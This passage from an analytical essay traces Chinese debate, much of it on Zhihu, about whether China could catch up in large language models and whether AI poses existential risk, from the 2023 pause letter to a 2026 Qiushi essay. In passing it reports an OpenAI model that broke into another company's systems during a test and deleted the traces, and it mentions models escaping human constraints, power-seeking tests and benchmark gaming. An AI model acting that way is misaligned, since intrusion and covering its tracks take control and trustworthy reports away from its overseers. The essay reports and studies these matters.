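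Robin Li disagreed. The South China Morning Post reported that at a forum in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023 he called the repeated development of basic models "a huge waste of social resources". He said China needed a million applications, not a hundred large models. He criticised companies and cities for hoarding chips to train models from scratch, and said such models would show no emergent abilities because they had too few parameters and too little data. The Chinchilla paper had already shown that this last claim was too sweeping.

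Li also had a commercial interest in making this criticism. If other companies stopped training models, many would have to build their applications on someone else's, and he told the same audience that developers used Ernie Bot's interface more than those of the other 200 models combined. He repeated the criticism in July 2024.

People without a chatbot of their own had similar doubts. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld in September 2023, Tony Tung of the investment firm Gobi Partners said many companies had developed similar models with only "micro innovation". An analyst at Macquarie expected costs and chip restrictions to eliminate weaker models within six to twelve months. An entrepreneur told another outlet that companies joined in partly to avoid looking inactive.

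It is harder to say how much of the work was repackaging. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) explains that many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's Llama, which was free to download, and its architecture. This could mean training Meta's finished model a little further, which is cheap. It could also mean using Llama's design to train a new model from scratch, which is more expensive and still required the lab to gather the data and run the training.

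High benchmark scores did not distinguish the serious developers from the rest. Developers often reported their own results, and they could train a model to do well on a particular test without making it much more useful. Huang's complaint about benchmarks applied here too, because a company that wanted a successful launch had an even stronger reason than an academic to chase scores.

### Zhihu's own stake

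Zhihu had a financial stake in the argument it hosted. On one day in February 2023, its shares rose as much as 57.42% and closed up 39.57%, according to the Global Times. The rise made shareholders nearly HK$3 billion (US$382 million) richer, according to the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT drives crazy Chinese tech stock runs in Hong Kong, Shanghai*. Part of the rise came from investors' enthusiasm for anything connected with ChatGPT. A maker of handwriting-recognition software, for example, more than doubled in value over eight trading days.

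The hope that Zhihu's archive would be useful made some sense. If Xiao was right that the open Chinese web was full of rubbish, a private collection of long answers by engineers and academics was worth more. Zhihu was also one of the closed platforms Xiao complained about.

On 13 April Zhihu announced Zhihaitu AI, a model trained with the Beijing start-up ModelBest, and said it had invested in the company. Pandaily's *Online Q&A Platform Zhihu Releases Large-scale Model* reports that the model was first used to summarise answers, a task Zhihu had once given to users but dropped because there was too much to read. In late May Zhihu presented Luca, a chatbot that could write essays and code, and began internal tests of a search tool that combined users' answers into one. *Zhihu raises curtain on large language model Luca* (Fan, 2023) describes Luca as a joint product, whereas Feng's *China's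 Quora-like platform Zhihu embeds AI feature on Q&A service* calls it ModelBest's own. People who debated on Zhihu whether China could catch up were therefore writing on the site of a company that had invested in a Chinese model developer and was building AI tools to summarise its users' answers.

### How the predictions turned out

The people who expected China to catch up were largely right, though it took longer than some had hoped. In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, said that the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5, the family behind the original ChatGPT (Global Times, *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing*, 2023). In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model good and cheap enough to send American technology shares down.

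Chinese developers did especially well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By 4 December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings, but the download figures also suggest a Chinese lead in open models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, though they are some months behind the strongest American models.

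The commenters who thought censorship would prevent any Chinese ChatGPT were wrong. Chips remained a constraint, but a less decisive one than many had feared. Chinese labs responded partly by using "mixture of experts" designs, which run only some of a model's parameters for each word and so need less computing power.

Liang's complaint about fundamental research has held up better, because catching up with a known product does not show that a country would have invented it. People at a more recent AI summit started by a Tsinghua laboratory were still discussing the problem. A summary on the investor site Longport concludes that China lacks "tolerance for uncertainty" more than it lacks high scores.

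## How existential risk entered the discussion

Before ChatGPT, Zhihu users who feared losing control of AI had mostly got the idea from films. In 2023, scientists who had helped build the technology began voicing the same fear, and their warnings soon reached Chinese technology readers. Few of the Zhihu answers to those warnings are still easy to find. The arguments that survive from that year come mostly from the press, other forums and the scientists themselves.

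### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Fortune (2023). They argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted labs to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules with independent experts, and governments to impose the pause if the labs refused it.

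The English text reached FishC, a Chinese programming forum, almost at once. A user called 不二如是 (2023) posted it late on 29 March and asked the forum's subtitling group to translate it. The thread had 2,809 views but only four replies.

Some Chinese scientists signed, including Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a Peking University professor and a leader of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang wrote in 2015 that machines might surpass the human brain and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI. Another signatory, Cai, said that people used to think they had decades or even centuries to prepare, but "we only have a couple of years", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese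 AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason, but he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the signatories. The statement did not call for work to stop, so people who opposed a pause could sign it too.

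In June, speakers at BAAI's annual conference, a major Chinese event, discussed existential risk at length. Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both spoke by video link. In earlier years, neither this conference nor the World AI Conference in Shanghai had held a dedicated discussion of the risks of advanced AI.

In November a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He stressed that AI must remain under human control and that developing countries needed more of a say. China signed the summit's declaration, which called for more research on the safety of the most advanced AI (Concordia AI, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). Several Chinese academics at the summit, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had signed a much stronger statement. They warned of an "existential risk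 to humanity" in the coming decades. They wanted developers to register their advanced systems, build in a way to shut them down immediately, and spend 30% of their research budgets on safety.

### Whether the danger was real

People who wanted safety research to start immediately argued that AI was improving faster than anyone's understanding of it. Huang said AI was frightening because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do. If nobody can check what such a system has learned, and finding out how to check takes years, waiting until the system is dangerous to start the research would be reckless.

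Some Chinese academics told the National Business Daily in April 2023 that GPT-4 only did what people told it to. They thought self-awareness was the threshold that mattered, and that GPT-4 was nowhere near it. But a system without self-awareness can still cause harm if it pursues a goal in a way its makers did not expect.

Zhang Bo (张钹), one of the founders of AI research in China, had made a related point in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, which is very different from a machine seizing power. His remark is a good answer to the academics who were waiting for self-awareness, but it is weak evidence that AI could wipe out humanity.

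Others thought the warnings were hype. By 3 April uSMART Securities had reported in Chinese that four experts whose research the pause letter cited were unhappy with it, in *馬斯克等千人聯名呼籲暫停研發更強大的AI* ("Musk and a thousand others call for a pause on more powerful AI"). Critics accused the Future of Life Institute, funded mainly by Musk's foundation, of putting imagined doomsdays ahead of racist and sexist bias in existing systems. Emily Bender, who had co-written the octopus paper, also dismissed the letter as hype.

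There were reasons to suspect that the warnings were self-interested. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and a pause would have hurt OpenAI and helped its rivals. Musk started his own AI company a few months later. But a warning given for selfish reasons can still be true, and self-interest fits some of the people involved much better than others. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google, and Huang's lab trained large models itself.

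Many people who called existential risk science fiction, or had more pressing worries, wanted attention to go to jobs, fraud, privacy and bias. These harms were already happening, so researchers could count the victims and test remedies. Even before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo had called AI safety "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern" and pointed to fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). He was also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he had a commercial reason to stress problems that customers already had.

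Worries about near-term harms and existential risk overlapped more than the quarrel suggested. The pause letter listed propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control over civilisation. Research into why models behave unpredictably might help with both. But a law against deepfake fraud would do little to contain a system that its developers could not control, so people still had to decide which risks to prioritise.

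A more specifically Chinese objection was that China should not stop while it was behind. Lao Mein (2023), in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, asked readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that some Americans were acting in good faith in seeking a treaty to limit AI, just as the United States was trying to cripple China's AI industry. Lao Mein thought that no one would try this, because China would not settle for second place in the AI race.

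This was a weak objection to the pause letter itself. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no Chinese lab had one, so a six-month pause would have left Chinese developers free to continue and given them time to catch up. The objection is much stronger against a permanent limit, which might have kept China in second place, or against inspections by a country that was already restricting China's chip supply.

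No pause followed. Huang claimed in 2025 that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he said that people should respond to a spear that is too sharp by building a stronger shield rather than blunting the spear. His own lab has not produced much research on such defenses.

### How common the fear was

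Two large studies of Chinese social media cover these months, but both are mainly about education. In *社会公众如何看待 ChatGPT+教育？* ("How does the public view ChatGPT and education?"), Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 25,170 items from seven platforms, including Zhihu, Weibo and the video app Douyin. They searched for ChatGPT together with words such as "teaching", "school" and "research". After removing duplicates and items that two specialists disagreed about, they kept 20,806, dated from 1 December 2022 to 30 March 2023. A statistical model then grouped the words into seven topics:

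| Topic | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Effects on teaching | 20.2 |
| How ChatGPT works | 19.3 |
| Use in schools | 15.2 |
| Children's future jobs | 14.7 |
| Effects on the technology industry | 12.7 |
| Effects on academic research | 11.0 |
| Digital reform of education | 6.9 |

Liu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify the comments by opinion, and checked samples against experts' classifications. They describe four typical views, which together cover 8,692 comments. In 53% of these, people saw ChatGPT as a good assistant for teachers, and in 28% they saw ethical risks, such as false information, leaks of private data and fraud. The study does not give separate results for Zhihu.

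None of the seven topics is about losing control of AI, but this is weak evidence of how many people feared it, because the search found posts about human extinction only if they also contained a search word about education or research. The collection also ended the day after the pause letter reached FishC.

Tian and colleagues studied Weibo over a longer period, comparing posts from before GPT-4's release with posts from the seven weeks after it, up to 4 May. They used a language model to label each post positive, negative or neutral. Most posts about ChatGPT in education were neutral, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Attitudes became more favourable after GPT-4's release, even though the second period included the pause letter. Users worried about privacy, bias, mistakes, fairness and relying too much on AI. A search for "moral ethics" found only 204 posts from before the release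 and 129 from after it, compared with thousands about homework.

The researchers left Zhihu out because they thought its audience was too specialised to represent the public. That makes sense for a study of public opinion, but the results may not apply to the engineers and students who argued about AI on Zhihu.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, reviewed the available opinion surveys in October 2023 and found them out of date, small and often vague. The surveys gave weak evidence that most people expected AI to do more good than harm. In one survey, both the public and AI scholars thought AGI posed an existential risk but wanted people to develop it anyway. Concordia AI took this to mean respondents thought the risk was controllable. They may also have thought it was small, or that someone else would build AGI if China did not.

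A later survey of students at elite Chinese universities also found more optimism than worry. The students ranked AI low among possible threats to humanity's existence, though they may still have seen some danger in it and feared other threats, such as nuclear war, more.

The optimism has lasted. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that in a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The article suggests that one reason may be that people in China can already ride in driverless taxis and use medical chatbots to avoid long hospital queues.

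### Two views of China's AI safety community

Lao Mein's post on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people discuss AI risk, was a reply to optimists abroad. Some of them had read a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might agree to a treaty. Lao Mein called it a public relations statement that nobody in China was talking about, and said people were discussing how bad Baidu's model was compared with ChatGPT.

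Lao Mein had also looked through China's AI safety forums and found mostly expatriates and people living abroad, writing mostly in English. The only significant organisation was Anyuan (安远), Concordia AI's Chinese name. Only one group was doing technical alignment work, and its founder paid for it out of pocket.

When Lao Mein's colleagues heard about the danger, they did not deny it. They usually found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for such work, and went back to what they were doing. Lao Mein thought that AI safety was not even a strange idea in China, and that people considered it briefly and then forgot it.

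Others who knew China disagreed. One commenter had recently given Sanlian Life Week magazine an interview about AI safety, which got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. But the commenter had not lived in China since 2015, and readers of such an interview are probably more interested in the subject than most people. Another reader complained that Lao Mein gave almost no evidence.

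Six months later, by contrast, Concordia AI found that at least 13 notable Chinese labs had published early versions of safety papers in the previous year, and that experts now regularly debated the risks of advanced AI. In its 2024 report, it counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. Some researchers, for example, tested language models for power-seeking behavior.

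Concordia AI's count also includes papers on watermarks and deepfakes, which have little to do with extinction. Research on language models was growing quickly everywhere, so the number of safety papers could rise without their share of the research increasing. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, so a lab or an industry association that "works on AI safety" may mostly be protecting data or filtering content.

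Lao Mein and Concordia AI were looking at different people. Lao Mein knew what colleagues said at work and what people posted on a few forums, but knew little about what researchers were about to publish. Concordia AI could count papers, speeches and signatures, but these are weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer thinks. It also works to build up the field, which gives it a reason to notice growth. Lao Mein, writing before the extinction statement, the BAAI conference and Bletchley, expected the field to look the same in five years if nothing changed, but research, at least, changed within a year.

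Experts' public statements are also hard to interpret, because Chinese scientists avoid openly contradicting the Communist Party and some may want to appear far-sighted. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the statements were not a show for foreigners. Many came from speeches in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

### From AI 2027 to Qiushi

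Zhihu's own discussion of existential risk is easier to see in 2025. On 3 April, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The next day, a Zhihu user asked for opinions on the forecast. Within about three days, the question had more than 36 answers and 155,480 views.

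The answers repeated most of the arguments of 2023. Two users called the forecast "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. Hu Yiming accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment would be, and warned against developing AGI behind closed doors. Arima Kana took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been good. Many objected that it made China the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by this user's figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants.

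This thread was franker than much of the Chinese press. An article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper gave a timeline of the scenario with everything about China removed.

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on *AI 2027* and three other Western essays about advanced AI. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays covered it at length. One financial news site translated nearly all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that called the Chinese Communist Party a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, since the original essays were freely accessible in China.

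The warnings about AI itself were reported largely unchanged. Of the 61 sources, 85% summarised the essays without taking a position. Zhihu had the liveliest discussions. Threads there on *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views, and those on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. One user wrote, "We are now seconds before this car goes out of control", and described the passengers in the back still discussing where to eat.

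Duff calls this serious and sympathetic engagement. That may be too generous, because a writer who is cautious or has no opinion can also write a neutral summary, and a page view only shows that someone opened the article. Duff also looked only at articles about these four essays, so the study doesn't measure how much of Chinese writing on AI deals with such risks.

By September 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing their own warnings, and the risk had become harder to dismiss as science fiction. *AI发展警告* (2026) ("A warning about AI's development"), which the Chinese technology site Huxiu took from a WeChat account, grants that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. But it argues that readers can no longer treat the threat as outsiders' fantasy now that the people building the models are raising the alarm.

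In 2023, sceptics said that GPT-4 only did what people told it. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous is AI really?"), the well-known science writer Fang Shimin (2026) accepted that AI could escape control and cause a major disaster, though he still thought that people who expected it to exterminate humanity had read too much science fiction. He wrote that such a disaster was becoming more likely as companies tried to build models that improve themselves, and cited an OpenAI model that had broken into another company's systems during an internal test and deleted the traces.

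Chinese officials sent mixed signals. In January 2026 the People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke wrote that in September China rejected the latest American warnings as "fearmongering". She thought Beijing was more afraid that people would use AI to tear society apart.

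Two months later the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay signed Qing Yuan with a much starker warning. The essay describes signs that the most advanced models are already escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November.

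The warning is one sentence long and follows others about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the essay is about poor countries' lack of computing power, slow international rule-making and the export controls of "certain countries". It does not propose slowing AI down, and some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.
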